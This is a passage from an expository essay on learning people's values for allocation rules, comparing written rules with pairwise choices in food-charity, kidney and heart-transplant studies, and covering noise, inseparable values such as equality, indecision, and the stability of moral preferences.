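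Oregon tried something similar when it ranked treatments for its public health programme around 1990. Its draft list combined costs with people's ratings of health states, and placed tooth capping above surgery for ectopic pregnancy, which can be fatal without treatment. The state revised the list after an outcry.

In *Individual Utilities Are Inconsistent with Rationing Choices* (1996), Peter Ubel, George Loewenstein and colleagues asked people to evaluate health conditions and then to decide how many people cured of one condition would be worth as much as a smaller number cured of a more serious one. People rejected the priorities that their own evaluations implied and gave much more priority to the severely ill when they had to decide whom to treat.

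One possible explanation is that the ratings are inaccurate at the top of the scale. Someone who rates a painful knee at 95 may mean only "slightly worse than perfect health", without thinking that curing 20 such knees is worth as much as saving a life. Another is that the ratings accurately measure how much a person would gain from a cure, but this is only one consideration in deciding whom to treat. Many people also think that the worst off should come first, even when others would gain more in total, and a rating of one's own health doesn't capture that view.

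The second explanation matters for anyone who builds an allocation rule from separate judgements. A food charity could ask people how bad it is to live in a district with 45% poverty and how annoying it is to drive for half an hour, then combine the answers into a score. The people who answered might reject the resulting allocations, because nobody had asked them who should get the food. The food project avoided this mistake because people wrote their rules and made their choices with the same question in mind. The conflict that Ubel and colleagues found therefore does not directly explain F3's gap.

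In the health study, people gave more priority to those in greatest need when they had to decide whom to treat, whereas F3 gave them less when she compared recipients. The health results are therefore evidence against the idea that people are generous in principle but hard-headed in practice. Deciding whom to treat led people to consider how severe other people's conditions were, which a rating of a single health state leaves out. Comparing recipients apparently led F3 to consider the problems of getting food delivered.

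### Which explanations hold up for allocation?

Range neglect has the strongest support as a general problem. Experiments show it directly, and as a matter of arithmetic it will distort any rule in which people state a feature's importance without thinking about its range. It probably affected the shift workers' ratings more than the food project's rules. Limited self-insight also occurs, but recent work suggests that earlier studies exaggerated it, and it explains inaccurate descriptions of past choices better than rules about what ought to happen.

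The prominence effect is well supported for simple choices with two attributes. But in the food project, it predicts F3's pattern only if travel time was already her top priority, and the shift workers' results are evidence against it. The results on health ratings give a strong reason not to derive allocations from answers to other questions, but the food project asked the same question in both tasks.

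The remaining explanation is that people think differently about recipients in general than about particular ones. It fits what F3 said better than the other explanations do, but for allocation rules it is still conjecture. The broader theory behind it has also lost much of its support, and the food project had no control group. Some of F3's gap may have come from what she happened to remember about drivers, some from the order of the tasks, and some from a considered view that a charity has to look after its volunteers. We can't tell from her answers how much came from each.

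## What can comparisons of single cases not reveal?

Noise, memory and shifts of attention can all make a person's choices depart from their rule. But even for someone who knew exactly what they valued and never made a mistake, the rule would sometimes differ from the model fitted to their choices. The model may be too simple for the way they choose, or they may care about something that no single case contains.

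### When the model has the wrong form

In interviews by Keswani and colleagues about kidney allocation, some people considered only whether a patient had dependants, so four children counted no more than one. Others considered time on the waiting list only from about the fifth year, because the interviewers had told them that patients on dialysis live five to ten years on average. Seven interviewees ignored a feature they thought relevant if the two patients they were comparing differed on it only slightly.

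To see what a plain weighted sum does with such habits, suppose a volunteer doesn't mind any trip of up to 30 minutes. A longer trip, the volunteer thinks, should count against a recipient as much as 30 percentage points of poverty count in its favour. The weighted sum has to charge the same amount for every minute. If travel times range evenly from 0 to 60 minutes, the straight line closest to the volunteer's view (the one with the smallest average squared error) charges 0.75 points per minute. It then makes mistakes in both directions:

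| Nearer recipient | Poorer recipient | Volunteer picks | Model picks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 minutes, 20% poverty | 25 minutes, 30% poverty | Poorer | Nearer |
| 25 minutes, 20% poverty | 35 minutes, 35% poverty | Nearer | Poorer |

In the first pair, the model subtracts 15 points for 20 extra minutes that the volunteer doesn't mind at all. In the second, it subtracts 7.5 points for ten minutes, where the volunteer would subtract 30. The rate would have to be below 0.5 points per minute to get the first pair right and above 1.5 to get the second right. No single rate can do both, however many questions the volunteer answers.

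Held-out accuracy does little to reveal this. If poverty rates also range evenly from 0 to 60%, the model's predictions match the volunteer's choices on about 89% of random pairs. Its errors come from favouring the nearer recipient too strongly when both trips fall on the same side of 30 minutes, and too weakly when a few extra minutes take one trip past 30. A researcher could still find the threshold by sorting the wrong predictions by travel time.

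Cousins and colleagues account for this possibility with models that first edit each feature and then combine the results in a fixed way, for instance with Bradley-Terry. The volunteer's edit would turn travel time into "over 30 minutes or not", and a weighted sum would then reproduce every choice. An edit can also depend on other features, so distance could count for more when the food is hot.

Some habits don't fit even this form, because an edit applies to one candidate at a time. It can't represent someone who ignores small differences. In the earlier example with poverty rates of 20%, 24% and 28%, such a person may choose C over D, D over E, and E over C. A model that gives every recipient a fixed score must get at least one of these choices wrong. The same can happen with people who just count how many features favour each candidate, which psychologists call tallying.

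### Values that depend on the other decisions

A better model can accommodate a threshold, because the threshold affects the person's choices. Flanigan and Si study values for which choices may provide no usable evidence, because these values concern the whole pattern of decisions. They give three main examples. An egalitarian wants nobody to receive too little in the long run. Someone who believes in proportionality wants particular groups to receive particular shares. Someone who believes in equal treatment wants the same decision for two candidates who differ only in, say, their race. Where the food goes on other days can affect whether any of these values favours recipient A or recipient B today.

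A value is *separable* if its verdict on one case doesn't depend on the decisions in other cases. To make this precise, let u(F) measure how well a decision rule F satisfies the value. Take a case x with two possible recipients, y and z, and change F's decision in that case only. The value's preference for y over z is the gap

Δ(F) = u(F with y chosen in x) − u(F with z chosen in x)

The value is perfectly separable if this gap is the same for every rule F. Concern for poor districts is usually separable in this way, since sending bread to B today meets just as much need whatever happens to tomorrow's bread. A value is inseparable if the gap is positive for some rules and negative for others. It is perfectly inseparable if the gap is +δ for exactly half of all rules and −δ for the other half.

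Flanigan and Si prove that egalitarianism is inseparable in every case if there are at least three recipients, any two of them may compete for any good, and recipients benefit only from what they get themselves. These conditions are fairly ordinary. Perfect inseparability occurs only under narrower conditions, but it has the most drastic consequences.

### Two parcels, a sister and a stranger

Their example has two goods and two recipients, one of whom is related to the person answering. Suppose the goods are food parcels and the recipients are the person's sister and a stranger, who would benefit equally from either parcel. The person gives equality a weight of 0.9 and family a weight of 0.1. The equality score is twice the smaller share of the parcels, and the family score is the sister's share.

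| Decision rule | Equality | Family | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both to the sister | 0 | 1 | 0.10 |
| One each (either way round) | 1 | 0.5 | 0.95 |
| Both to the stranger | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Now a researcher asks who should get the first parcel, without mentioning the second. If the second goes to the stranger, equality favours the sister by 1. If the second goes to the sister, equality favours the stranger by 1. Two of the four possible rules give the second parcel to the stranger and two give it to the sister, so equality cancels out. Family favours the sister by 0.5 in either case, which comes to 0.05 after weighting. The person therefore leans towards the sister, and does the same when asked about the second parcel.

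The comparison model represents the person as caring only about family, and the resulting rule gives both parcels to the sister. That rule scores 0.10, when 0.95 was possible. Even if the person gave family a weight of only 0.01, they would still favour the sister each time, and the learned rule would score 0.01. If the same person wrote the rule themselves, they could write "one each".

The general theorem covers any set of values. Suppose some of a person's values are perfectly inseparable. Delete them and rescale the remaining weights so that they add up to 1. A person with only the remaining values would answer every single-case question with the same probabilities as the original person, apart from the overall level of noise. In symbols, let M be the full set of values and M′ the reduced set, and let h be the curve that turns score gaps into probabilities (in Bradley-Terry, the logistic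 curve). For every level of consistency β there is another level β′ such that

h(β × gap in M) = h(β′ × gap in M′) for every question

The proof uses a symmetry. A perfectly inseparable value provides evidence for y in the form of a list with equally many entries of +δ and −δ. Its evidence for z is the same list with the signs reversed, which is the original list in a different order. Any summary of the list that ignores order gives the same number for y as for z, so the two cancel.

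In the example, β′ is a tenth of β, so a person with a strong concern for equality looks like someone who cares only about family and answers ten times less consistently. A researcher without an independent measure of the person's consistency can't tell these two people apart. Any weight on equality from 0 to just under 1 would fit the answers equally well. Neither unlimited data nor knowing in advance that the person might be an egalitarian would narrow this range.

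### How do people answer without knowing the rest?

The theorem assumes that people who don't know the other decisions consider every possible rule and treat them all alike. Hardly anyone does this. More plausibly, people guess what usually happens, and then the values no longer cancel out.

This makes equality visible, but the learned rule can still be wrong. Suppose the person in the example expects the other parcel to go to the sister with a probability of 75%. Equality now favours the stranger by 0.5 on average, or 0.45 after weighting, which outweighs the 0.05 for family. The person therefore names the stranger both times, and the learned rule gives both parcels to the stranger, which is the worst of the four possible results. The same happens at any probability above about 53%. Similarly, someone who knows that a food charity has neglected a certain pantry may pick that pantry every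 time, and a model without a record of past donations would keep favouring the pantry long after it had caught up.

Telling people about the other decisions works better. If the researcher says that either the sister or the stranger already has a parcel, the person picks whichever of them doesn't, which reveals the concern for equality. The food project did something like this by including each recipient's recent donations among the features. But every kind of pattern needs its own feature. People would need to see how much of the year's food each group had received to express a view about proportional shares, and how the rule treated a matching candidate to express a view about equal treatment.

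Another assumption is that the two sides are exactly balanced, which is seldom true of real cases. Flanigan and Si show that a slight imbalance can be just as misleading. Suppose the person's only value is that the sister should get 55% of the parcels and the stranger 45%, perhaps because the sister's household is a little larger, and that the person measures success by the squared distances from these targets. If the other parcel goes to the stranger, giving this one to the sister improves the score by 0.6. If the other goes to the sister, giving this one to the stranger improves it by 0.4. Someone who averages over the two possibilities names the sister both times, and the learned rule gives her 100% instead of 55%. Here the answers do contain some information about the value, but we can't interpret it with a model that assumes separability. This is why Flanigan and Si suggest asking people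 about their priorities first.

Finally, the theorem assumes that the person has to pick someone. A real egalitarian might well say "it depends on who gets the other one", an answer that forced comparisons don't allow. Flanigan and Si also simulate people who can report indecision, but those people have only separable values. The theorem shows that a person's concern for equality can disappear in this way, but the paper doesn't test how often this happens with real people.

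### Comparing the results of whole policies

Researchers can avoid much of this guesswork by asking about the pattern directly. Asked to choose between "both to your sister" and "one each", the person in the example would choose "one each". *Robust Active Preference Elicitation* (2020) proposes asking officials who allocate housing to homeless people in Los Angeles to compare whole policies. *Deploying a Robust Active Preference Elicitation Algorithm on MTurk* describes a trial of such comparisons with online workers, using British data on COVID-19 patients.

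Zilberstein and colleagues apply the idea to heart transplants and add a step. They first learn how much people care about each result of the system, then have a computer design a policy to achieve those results. They argue that questions like "patient A or patient B?" confuse means with ends, a distinction that John Dickerson and Tuomas Sandholm had drawn for kidney exchange in 2015. Someone who picks the sicker patient may want fewer deaths on the waiting list. Most people can't answer the factual question of whether always picking the sicker patient would achieve this, and what harm it might do. Very sick patients may live only a short time after a transplant, so a policy that prevents deaths on the list may save fewer years of life.

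In one of the study's comparisons, option B had 692 fewer deaths a year on the waiting list than option A, and each donor heart added 0.7 more years of life. But 95 fewer patients got a heart within a year of joining the list, and 55 fewer patients from disadvantaged communities got one at all. Participants could choose either option or answer "too close to call".

The 26 people who finished the roughly 40 questions came from academic communities, and 14 of them had doctorates, so they aren't representative of patients or the public. Another 22 people started but gave up.

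The algorithm assumes that a person's view of a policy is a weighted sum of six results. Zilberstein and colleagues prove that without some such restriction, the number of questions can grow exponentially with the number of results. The first phase narrows the range of possible weights, and the second searches for the person's favourite profile of results. The squares of each profile's six scores add up to 1, so the favourite profile has scores in the same proportions as the person's weights, and finding it reveals those weights. For example, with just two results and weights of 0.8 and 0.6, the profile (0.8, 0.6) has a weighted sum of 0.64 + 0.36 = 1, while (0.6, 0.8) has 0.96 and (1, 0) has 0.8.

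The search starts with millions of profiles. The person's answers rank a small random sample of them, and the algorithm discards every profile that, given this ranking, can't beat the best one in the sample. It repeats this until only a few are left. The profiles are hypothetical, and there may be no real policy that can achieve them. The learned weights can therefore be reused when medicine or the supply of hearts changes, but people may be judging trade-offs that will never arise.

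### Does a weighted sum of results describe people well?

On the ten test questions, the weighted sum is about 76% accurate, or 80% without the answers where the participant had said "too close to call". Zilberstein and colleagues also report 94% for the remaining answers if they don't count wrong predictions as errors where the model predicted only a small difference. That figure is less impressive than it looks, because a model is most likely to be wrong on close calls.

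Any thresholds or exceptions in the participants' written explanations could have given the language models an advantage, but the weighted sum still had a small lead. Using only the earlier answers and the explanations, the language models correctly predicted between 65% and 73% of the test answers. The best configuration also received the weighted sum's prediction, and still got four fewer of the 130 answers right than the weighted sum did. A difference of four answers doesn't prove that the weighted sum is better, and two of the three language models were small. But the explanations evidently didn't contain an easily usable correction to the weighted sum's predictions.

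A weighted sum also limits what people can express about equality, even when they compare whole policies. Suppose a researcher describes the results in the earlier example as the number of parcels for the sister and the number for the stranger. "One each" is then halfway between "both to the sister" and "both to the stranger", so any weighted sum gives it a score halfway between theirs, and it can never beat both. To capture the person's main value, the researcher has to add another result, such as the number of parcels for whoever gets fewer.

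The heart study has a similar limitation. It includes the transplant rate for patients from disadvantaged communities, but not the gap between their rate and everyone else's. Someone who wants to close the gap can only favor a higher rate, and the model will still score increases as improvements after the gap has closed.

### How good is the optimised policy?

Zilberstein and colleagues averaged the participants' weights and trained a neural network to choose recipients based on those averages. They trained it on US data from January to March 2019 and tested it in a simulation of the following nine months. The table compares the network with current US policy and with a simple rule that gives each heart to the patient predicted to gain the most years of life. The last row shows each policy's total score divided by that of an ideal allocation made with full knowledge of the future.

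| Result | Average weight | Current policy | Most years gained | Optimised policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Years of life gained per heart | 0.37 | 4.5 | 10.2 | 10.1 |
| One-year survival without a transplant | 0.28 | 87.3% | 87.4% | 87.4% |
| Transplant within a year | 0.12 | 45.4% | 47.8% | 47.5% |
| Transplant rate, disadvantaged communities | 0.09 | 58.8% | 60.8% | 66.2% |
| Transplant rate, patients who are biologically hard to match | 0.10 | 58.5% | 56.2% | 59.5% |
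| Miles travelled per heart | 0.04 | 610 | 745 | 731 |
| Share of the ideal score | | 0.66 | 0.92 | 0.95 |

The optimised policy does better than the current one on everything except distance, which participants cared about least. But most of the improvement doesn't depend on asking people about their values, since the simple rule, which uses none of the participants' answers, already reaches 0.92. The elicited weights mainly raise the transplant rate for the two disadvantaged groups, with almost no loss in years of life.

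The ratios also depend on where the scales begin, so 0.66 doesn't mean that current policy delivers two thirds of what people want. The survival scale, for instance, runs from 50% to 100%. If it started at 0% and each percentage point kept its value, every policy's score would rise by 0.28, and the current policy's ratio would go from 0.66 to 0.79. The policies' order wouldn't change.

The ratios also don't measure how well the policy serves any one participant. Participants' weights on survival without a transplant averaged 0.28 with a standard deviation of 0.20, so some people cared about it a great deal and others hardly at all. To represent one person's view, the researchers would have to optimise a policy for that person's weights.

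### What do people lose sight of?

People who compare whole policies no longer see individual patients, but some of their values may concern details about those patients. Several of the people Keswani and colleagues interviewed gave priority to patients with dependants, and one valued more highly "the life that is supporting other lives". Others thought that patients who had ignored warnings about their health had a weaker claim. None of the six results in the heart study reflects either view.

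Zilberstein and colleagues could reply that such views are often about ends. Someone who favours parents may want fewer children to lose a parent, and the researchers could add that as a seventh result. This reply works when the reason for a view concerns the future, but less well for the view about ignored warnings, if the point is that people should bear responsibility for what they did, whatever the consequences. Keswani and colleagues note that earlier work has found such considerations hard to express as a quantity to maximise.

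People may also object to how a policy reaches its results. Almost all the interviewees said without prompting that race, gender, religion and sexual orientation should play no part in allocating kidneys. Two policies could have identical results on all six measures even though only one ignores a patient's religion. A participant who sees only the results can't tell them apart, so comparisons of whole policies, like comparisons of single cases, can fail to reveal a concern for equal treatment. The researchers could forbid the policy to use certain features, but they would first have to ask people which ones.

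Adding more results would cover some of these gaps but make the questions longer. Each comparison already had six results to weigh, and 22 of the 48 people who started gave up.

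## Are people's choices between cases steady enough to learn from?

A person's answer to any kind of question is a good guide to their values only if they would give it again. Most of the evidence comes from kidney allocation, where researchers have put the same case to the same person up to 20 times. People almost always answer easy cases the same way, but they often contradict themselves on hard ones. Asking more questions will average out these contradictions if they are noise, but it won't be enough if the person is changing their mind or never had a settled view.

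### How choices about kidneys first became weights

In a kidney exchange, patients swap donors when their own willing donors are incompatible with them. An algorithm looks for the set of swaps that gives the most patients a kidney, and sometimes several sets tie. Freedman, Schaich Borg and colleagues (2020), in *Adapting a Kidney Exchange Algorithm to Align with Human Values*, used the public's views to break such ties.

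The researchers first asked 100 online workers to name four facts about a patient that a kidney policy morally ought to consider, and four that it ought not to. Age was named most often as a fact to consider (80 mentions), though the instructions had used it as an example. Behaviour that affects health, such as drinking, had 53 mentions, and general health had 44. Having dependents had only 18, so the researchers left it out. But people answering an open question don't always think of everything that matters to them. When Keswani and colleagues later interviewed 20 people and also suggested features to them, 12 considered dependents relevant.

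Another 289 workers then chose between patients who differed on up to three features, which were age (30 or 70), drinking (one alcoholic drink a month or five a day), and other major health problems (none or skin cancer in remission). These features make eight kinds of patient, and each worker judged all 28 possible pairs. Young, healthy light drinkers won 94% of their comparisons. Healthy 70-year-old light drinkers won 56%, and 30-year-old heavy drinkers with cancer in remission won 44%. Freedman and colleagues used everyone's choices together to estimate one weight for each kind of patient.

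In a simulated exchange, the algorithm always maximised the number of transplants first and used the weights only to break ties. The exact weights hardly mattered as long as the eight kinds of patient stayed in the same order. But a patient's place in that order considerably affected their chances of a transplant if they and their donor had a hard-to-match combination of blood types, such as a type O patient with a type A donor.

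Small errors in the weights therefore matter here only if they reverse the order of two kinds of patient. But each person judged each pair only once, so nobody knows whether they would have given the same answers a week later.

### The same case, up to 20 times

*On The Stability of Moral Preferences* (Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues, 2024) reports two studies of how often people change their answers to the same case. Participants completed up to ten sessions over two weeks, making 60 choices between pairs of kidney patients in each. Six cases appeared in every session, and twice per session in the second study. The researchers shuffled the patients' positions and the order of the features to make the repeats harder to recognise. They analysed the answers of 19 people in the first study and 52 in the second.

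Three of the repeated cases were designed to be easy and three to be hard. In one hard case, the first patient would gain 25 years of life and had waited five years for a kidney, while the second would gain 20 years and had waited seven. The patients also differed in dependents, weight and ability to work.

Boerstler and colleagues showed people the same case several times and measured stability as the share of a person's answers that went to the patient they chose more often. On the easy cases, average stability was at least 99%. On the hard cases in the second study, it was 86% to 88%. Only 5 of the 52 people gave the same answer every time to all six cases.

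These percentages overstate how steady people are. If someone chooses the same patient 86% of the time, two of their answers picked at random will differ about a quarter of the time (2 × 0.86 × 0.14 = 0.24). Even someone who answered 20 times by tossing a coin would score about 59% on average, because the measure counts whichever patient they chose more often.

People's answers were less steady when the case was closer, meaning that the patients' scores in a model of the person's choices were less far apart. Haste doesn't seem to be the cause of the unsteady answers. People took longer over answers that departed from their usual choice, for example 13.7 seconds instead of 9.1 in one hard case. When a pop-up in the second study asked them to confirm each choice, they went back less than 2% of the time. The number of differences between the patients doesn't explain much either, since the patients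 in one of the easy cases differed on five features, as they did in the hard cases.

A random utility model predicts this. Even with fixed weights of 3 for closeness and 1 for poverty, the person in our earlier example picks recipient B over A 38% of the time. So unsteady answers to close cases don't by themselves prevent researchers from estimating the weights, although researchers need more answers to do it. The unsteadiness also limits how accurately any model can predict the person's choices.

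### Do the weights change, or only the answers?

A change in the weights themselves would be more serious. To check for this, Boerstler and colleagues fitted a separate model to each session, then calculated how often two models of the same person chose the same patient across every possible pair of patients. They did the same for models of different people, and for a simulated person who applied a strict priority order without error.

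| Average agreement between two models | Weighted sum, first study | Weighted sum, second study | Random forest, first study | Random forest, second study |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same person, different sessions | 85% | 83% | 81% | 80% |
| Different people | 80% | 78% | 75% | 73% |
| Simulated person with a fixed rule | 90% | 89% | 88% | 89% |

Models learned from a simulated person's answers disagreed in at least 10% of cases, even though the person's rule never changed, because 60 answers are too few to determine the rule exactly. Models learned from real people's answers disagreed more often. Boerstler and colleagues take this as evidence that people change how they decide from one session to the next.

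But the simulated person, unlike the real participants, also never gave a noisy answer, and noise alone could produce such a gap. As we saw earlier, if someone with fixed weights of 3 and 1 gives 50 noisy answers, the fitted model ranks B above A about one time in six. Two models fitted to different sets of 50 answers from that person would rank A and B differently 28% of the time. A fairer comparison would use a simulated person with fixed weights who is as noisy as the participants.

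Boerstler and colleagues also find it surprising that models of the same person from different sessions agreed only about five or six percentage points more than models of different people did. Part of the reason may be that they compared different people using models fitted to all of each person's sessions, but compared people with themselves using models fitted to one session each. Models fitted to fewer answers disagree more by chance, so the table probably understates how consistent people are between sessions.

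People's choices clearly contain a lasting pattern to learn. In *Towards Stable Preferences for Stakeholder-aligned Machine Learning*, Sheraz, Skorburg and colleagues (2024) fitted models to individual participants in what appear to be the same two surveys, and the models predicted 89% to 92% of held-out answers. This accuracy is somewhat inflated, since many random pairs are easy and the repeated cases could appear in both the training and the test data. Still, a model couldn't do this well if people's priorities changed greatly from day to day.

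### Noise or a change of mind?

*Moral Change or Noise?* (Keswani, Cousins and colleagues, 2025) repeated the experiment with many more people. Of the 1,410 participants, 404 gave valid answers in at least three sessions, held about two days apart. In one repeated case, they chose between an obese patient with no dependents and a patient of normal weight who had three dependents and two convictions for serious crimes, and who had been having one drink a day. On average, people departed from their usual answer 6% to 20% of the time, depending on the case.

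The time between sessions can help separate noise in a person's answers from change in their weights. If only the answers vary, models from two sessions should agree equally often whether the sessions are two days apart or eight. Agreement fell as the gap grew, but only slightly (correlation −0.12).

The models' predictions also got worse with time. In the least steady group of participants, a model trained on the first session was initially wrong about a quarter of the time. According to the study's regression, its error rate was roughly four percentage points higher by the end of the fifth session. In the steadiest group, the increase was about two points. Most of the models' errors were therefore there from the start. The small increase may mean that people's views drifted a little, but it could have another cause, such as people answering more carelessly as they tired of the task.

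Keswani and colleagues looked for different kinds of change by splitting the participants at the median twice, once by how steady their answers to the repeated cases were and once by how similar their models were from session to session.

| | Steadier models | Less steady models |
|---|---|---|
| Steadier answers | 147 people | 49 people |
| Less steady answers | 55 people | 153 people |

Because the dividing lines are medians, about half the participants had to count as unsteady, however consistent they all were. The differences between the groups are more informative. People with steadier answers relied increasingly on their most important feature as the sessions went on. Those with less steady answers but steadier models considered many features, and this changed little over time.

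The 153 people in the bottom right corner also considered many features, but the weights in their models shifted a lot. Keswani and colleagues suggest that these people may have treated each case independently or answered more randomly. Random answers would be enough to explain the shifts, since they make the fitted weights vary even if a person's priorities stay the same.

The right remedy depends on which explanation is correct. A person who relies on fewer and fewer features may be getting tired, in which case their earlier answers represent them better, or may have gradually worked out what matters to them, in which case their later answers do. The choices look the same in both cases, so Keswani and colleagues conclude that researchers also need to ask people for their reasons.

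### What people say while they choose

Some of those reasons come from 20 interviews that Keswani and colleagues conducted in 2024. Each person thought aloud about three pairs of kidney patients. The first was a dilemma built from features the person had called relevant, and the other two were hard cases from the study by Boerstler and colleagues. The interviewees split 14 to 6 on one of these hard cases and 12 to 8 on the other.

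Ten of the 20 interviewees used the thresholds and other non-linear rules described earlier. Four changed an opinion during the interview. When the interviewer asked for their reasons, two of them changed their minds about whether dependents matter. Another had said that a patient's ability to work shouldn't count, but then found it relevant as a sign of quality of life.

Six people expressed uncertainty about their judgments. Some wanted more information about the patients and said it might change their decision. Keswani and colleagues point out that people may fill in missing details differently on different occasions. For example, someone might imagine a patient's dependents as toddlers one day and teenagers the next, and choose differently without any change in their values.

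Others settled difficult choices by falling back on a single feature. One interviewee, "in a spot of indecisiveness", chose the patient who would gain more years of life. Another thought the pros and cons of the same two patients cancelled out, and chose the one who had waited longer. If people always fall back on the same feature, their answers will be steady even when they have no settled view, and a model will give that feature too much weight.

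### Two ways of being undecided

*Indecision* means having no settled choice. An undecided person may be indifferent, because nothing important tells the options apart, or in conflict, because strong reasons favour each side. When people are forced to choose, their answers don't show either state.

In 2021, Duncan McElfresh and others studied what happens when people can say they are undecided about who should get a kidney. *Who Gets the Kidney?* (Dickerson, Hosseini and colleagues, 2026) describes the 14 cases: nine in which the patients differed in only one respect (age, drinking or dependents) and five that involved trade-offs. According to Flanigan and Si, participants often used the option to be undecided. McElfresh's team proposed several explanations, such as that the patients' scores are close, or that both are low or both are high. Language models may be poor stand-ins for people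 here, because Dickerson and colleagues found that models from 2024 and 2025 rarely expressed indecision, even when they could choose to flip a coin.

Flanigan and Si also went back to the 20 interviews and looked for signs of indecision, such as hedging, self-correction, going back and forth, or discomfort with choosing. They found at least one sign in 18 interviews. In eight interviews, they found signs in two or more of the three cases. One person said of their choice, "I wouldn't sleep well after making this decision."

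The count of 18 is much higher than the original analysis's count of six people who expressed uncertainty, partly because people hedge easily when thinking aloud. The interviewers also chose difficult cases on purpose. The recoding shows that nearly everyone hesitates over some hard cases, but it doesn't show how often people are undecided about ordinary ones.

Flanigan and Si's model distinguishes indifference from conflict by adding up the reasons for each side separately. Suppose someone's weights are 0.6 for closeness and 0.4 for poverty, and recipients A and B tie. A's lead on closeness counts for 0.6 × 0.33 = 0.2, and B's lead on poverty counts for 0.4 × 0.50 = 0.2. The difference is 0 but the total is 0.4, which indicates conflict. For two nearly identical recipients, both would be about 0, which indicates indifference.

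The model sets one threshold for the total and another for the difference as a fraction of the total. If the total is below its threshold, the person is indifferent. If the total is high enough but the fraction is too small, the person is in conflict. With both thresholds at 0.25, our person is in conflict about A and B, because the total is 0.4 and the difference is less than a quarter of that.

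### What does it cost to force an answer?

Flanigan and Si simulated 40 people who had to choose even when they were undecided. An algorithm learned their weights by assuming that they always answered as the Bradley-Terry model predicts, but whenever they were undecided, they departed from the model in one of three ways. The table shows how much value the learned rules lost when selecting one of five candidates. The average loss is a share of the typical gap in value between the best and worst candidates, and the worst-case loss is a share of the largest possible gap.

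| What people did when undecided | Average loss | Worst-case loss |
|---|---|---|
| Tossed a coin | 0.5% | 21% |
| Went by the most important feature that favoured one side clearly | 1.1% | 17% |
| Chose the candidate more like themselves | 2.6% | 39% |

The average losses are small because an error in the weights rarely changes which of five random candidates comes first, and when it does, the top candidates usually have similar scores. The worst case is the set of candidates for which the error causes the largest loss. A food charity that places thousands of donations may care mostly about the average, but the worst case also matters in kidney allocation, where a single bad decision can lead to someone's death.

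The weights were affected more than the decisions. Their total error was 14% to 24% of the maximum possible. When people fell back on their most important feature, as some of the interviewees did, the algorithm overestimated that feature's weight in 38 of the 40 simulations, by 0.13 on average. Anyone who reads the weights as a description of a person's values would then think the feature matters more to that person than it does.

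### Why "undecided" is a useful answer

Flanigan and Si then let the simulated people say that they were undecided. With both thresholds at 0.4, the errors in the five weights added up to less than 0.05 after about 25 questions. Forced answers left a total error of 0.16 after 100 questions, even though those simulated people answered exactly as the algorithm assumed. Discarding the undecided answers raised the total error to 0.34. Asking people whether they were indifferent or in conflict made almost no difference, so a single "undecided" button would be enough.

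Allowing "undecided" as an answer helps because three possible answers divide the range of weights more finely than two. In the choice between A and B, if we ignore noise, a forced answer shows only whether the closeness weight is above or below 0.6. With thresholds of 0.25, "undecided" places it between 0.47 and 0.71, and a clear choice of A places it above 0.71. The advantage disappeared only when the thresholds were so high that people were undecided about almost everything.

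These results depend on several favourable assumptions. The simulated people had only separable values, and they judged candidates by a weighted sum of five known features whose weights never changed. The algorithm interpreted their indecision with the same model that had produced it. In that model, people report indifference without error, which makes their reports unusually informative.

Flanigan and Si acknowledge that real people might press "undecided" to save effort, and that the benefits may be smaller if an algorithm doesn't choose the questions. The simulations are a good reason to offer the option, but the gain in speed could be much smaller for real people.

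### Are written rules any steadier?

A written rule always gives the same answer to the same case, but so does a weighted sum once it has been fitted. None of these studies tested whether people would write the same rule again after, say, two weeks, without looking at their first version. Participants in the food project revised their rules during the session in which they wrote them, but never started again from scratch. In *Moral Change or Noise?*, people rated and ranked the features only once, after the fifth session.

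Those ratings do show that people can make steady choices without describing them accurately. The mismatch between the importance people gave to features and the importance inferred from their choices was, if anything, largest for those with the steadiest answers. They relied on few features but said that more mattered. The difference between the groups was only borderline significant, and it didn't appear when people ranked the features.

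The interviews give some reason to doubt that rules are steadier. The four people who changed their opinions changed them about whether a feature should count at all, which anyone writing a rule has to decide. When the interviewers described five ways of deciding, many people thought that adding up weighted features fitted them best, but they couldn't give precise weights. If asked for weights twice, they would probably give different ones.

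People who write a rule make a few decisions and can spend time on each, while people who choose between cases make dozens in about ten seconds apiece. People who write a rule can also test it on examples and correct it. This could make their rules steadier than their choices, even if the exact numbers vary.

A simple, direct test would have participants write a rule and answer about 60 comparisons, then do both again two weeks later. Researchers could then apply each person's two rules and two fitted models to the same cases and see whether the two rules agreed with each other more often than the two models did. In the studies by Boerstler and colleagues, two weighted sums fitted to the same person's answers from different sessions agreed in 83% to 85% of cases, which suggests roughly what written rules would have to beat.

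## When a person's rule and choices conflict, which is their real view?

Checking whether a person's rule or their choices are steadier over time can't resolve every conflict between the two, because both can be steady. Suppose both models from the earlier example came from one dispatcher at the food charity. The written rule gives up to 10 points for closeness and up to 20 for poverty, so it favors recipient B, who is in the poorer district. The model learned from the dispatcher's choices has weights of 3 for closeness and 1 for poverty, so it favors recipient A, who is nearer. If the dispatcher writes the same rule and makes the same choices two weeks later, we still don't know which model to use.

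The question is hard partly because "real view" can mean either the dispatcher's belief about who ought to get the food or the correct answer. That belief can be wrong even if it is sincere and settled. A model that votes on the dispatcher's behalf should reflect the dispatcher's belief, because people keep their vote even when they are mistaken. A dispatcher who wants a policy for their own decisions cares more about the correct answer. Lee and colleagues define a belief broadly, as having some attitude, stance or opinion about a proposition. By that definition, the dispatcher may have two conflicting beliefs.

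Philosophers have long argued about whether to trust principles or judgements about particular cases. They have mostly wanted to know what is right, so their arguments don't always show which model better represents the dispatcher.

### Should the principle correct the choices?

Peter Singer has argued since 1974 that a moral theory doesn't have to fit our reactions to particular cases. In *Ethics and Intuitions* (2005), he bases the argument on research into where those reactions come from. In one pair of cases, a runaway trolley is about to kill five people. Most people think it is right to divert the trolley onto a side track, where it will kill one person, but wrong to stop it by pushing a large stranger off a footbridge into its path.

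Many philosophers have looked for a principle that justifies treating these cases differently, while Joshua Greene looked for what causes people to do so. Brain scans showed more activity in areas associated with emotion when people considered harming someone in a direct, personal way, and those who approved of such harm to save more people took longer to answer. Singer's explanation is that for most of our evolutionary history people could only attack each other at close quarters, so we developed a strong reaction to pushing someone but not to flipping a switch. Since it makes no moral difference whether a way of killing existed a million years ago, Singer thinks there is no point in looking for a principle that fits both reactions.

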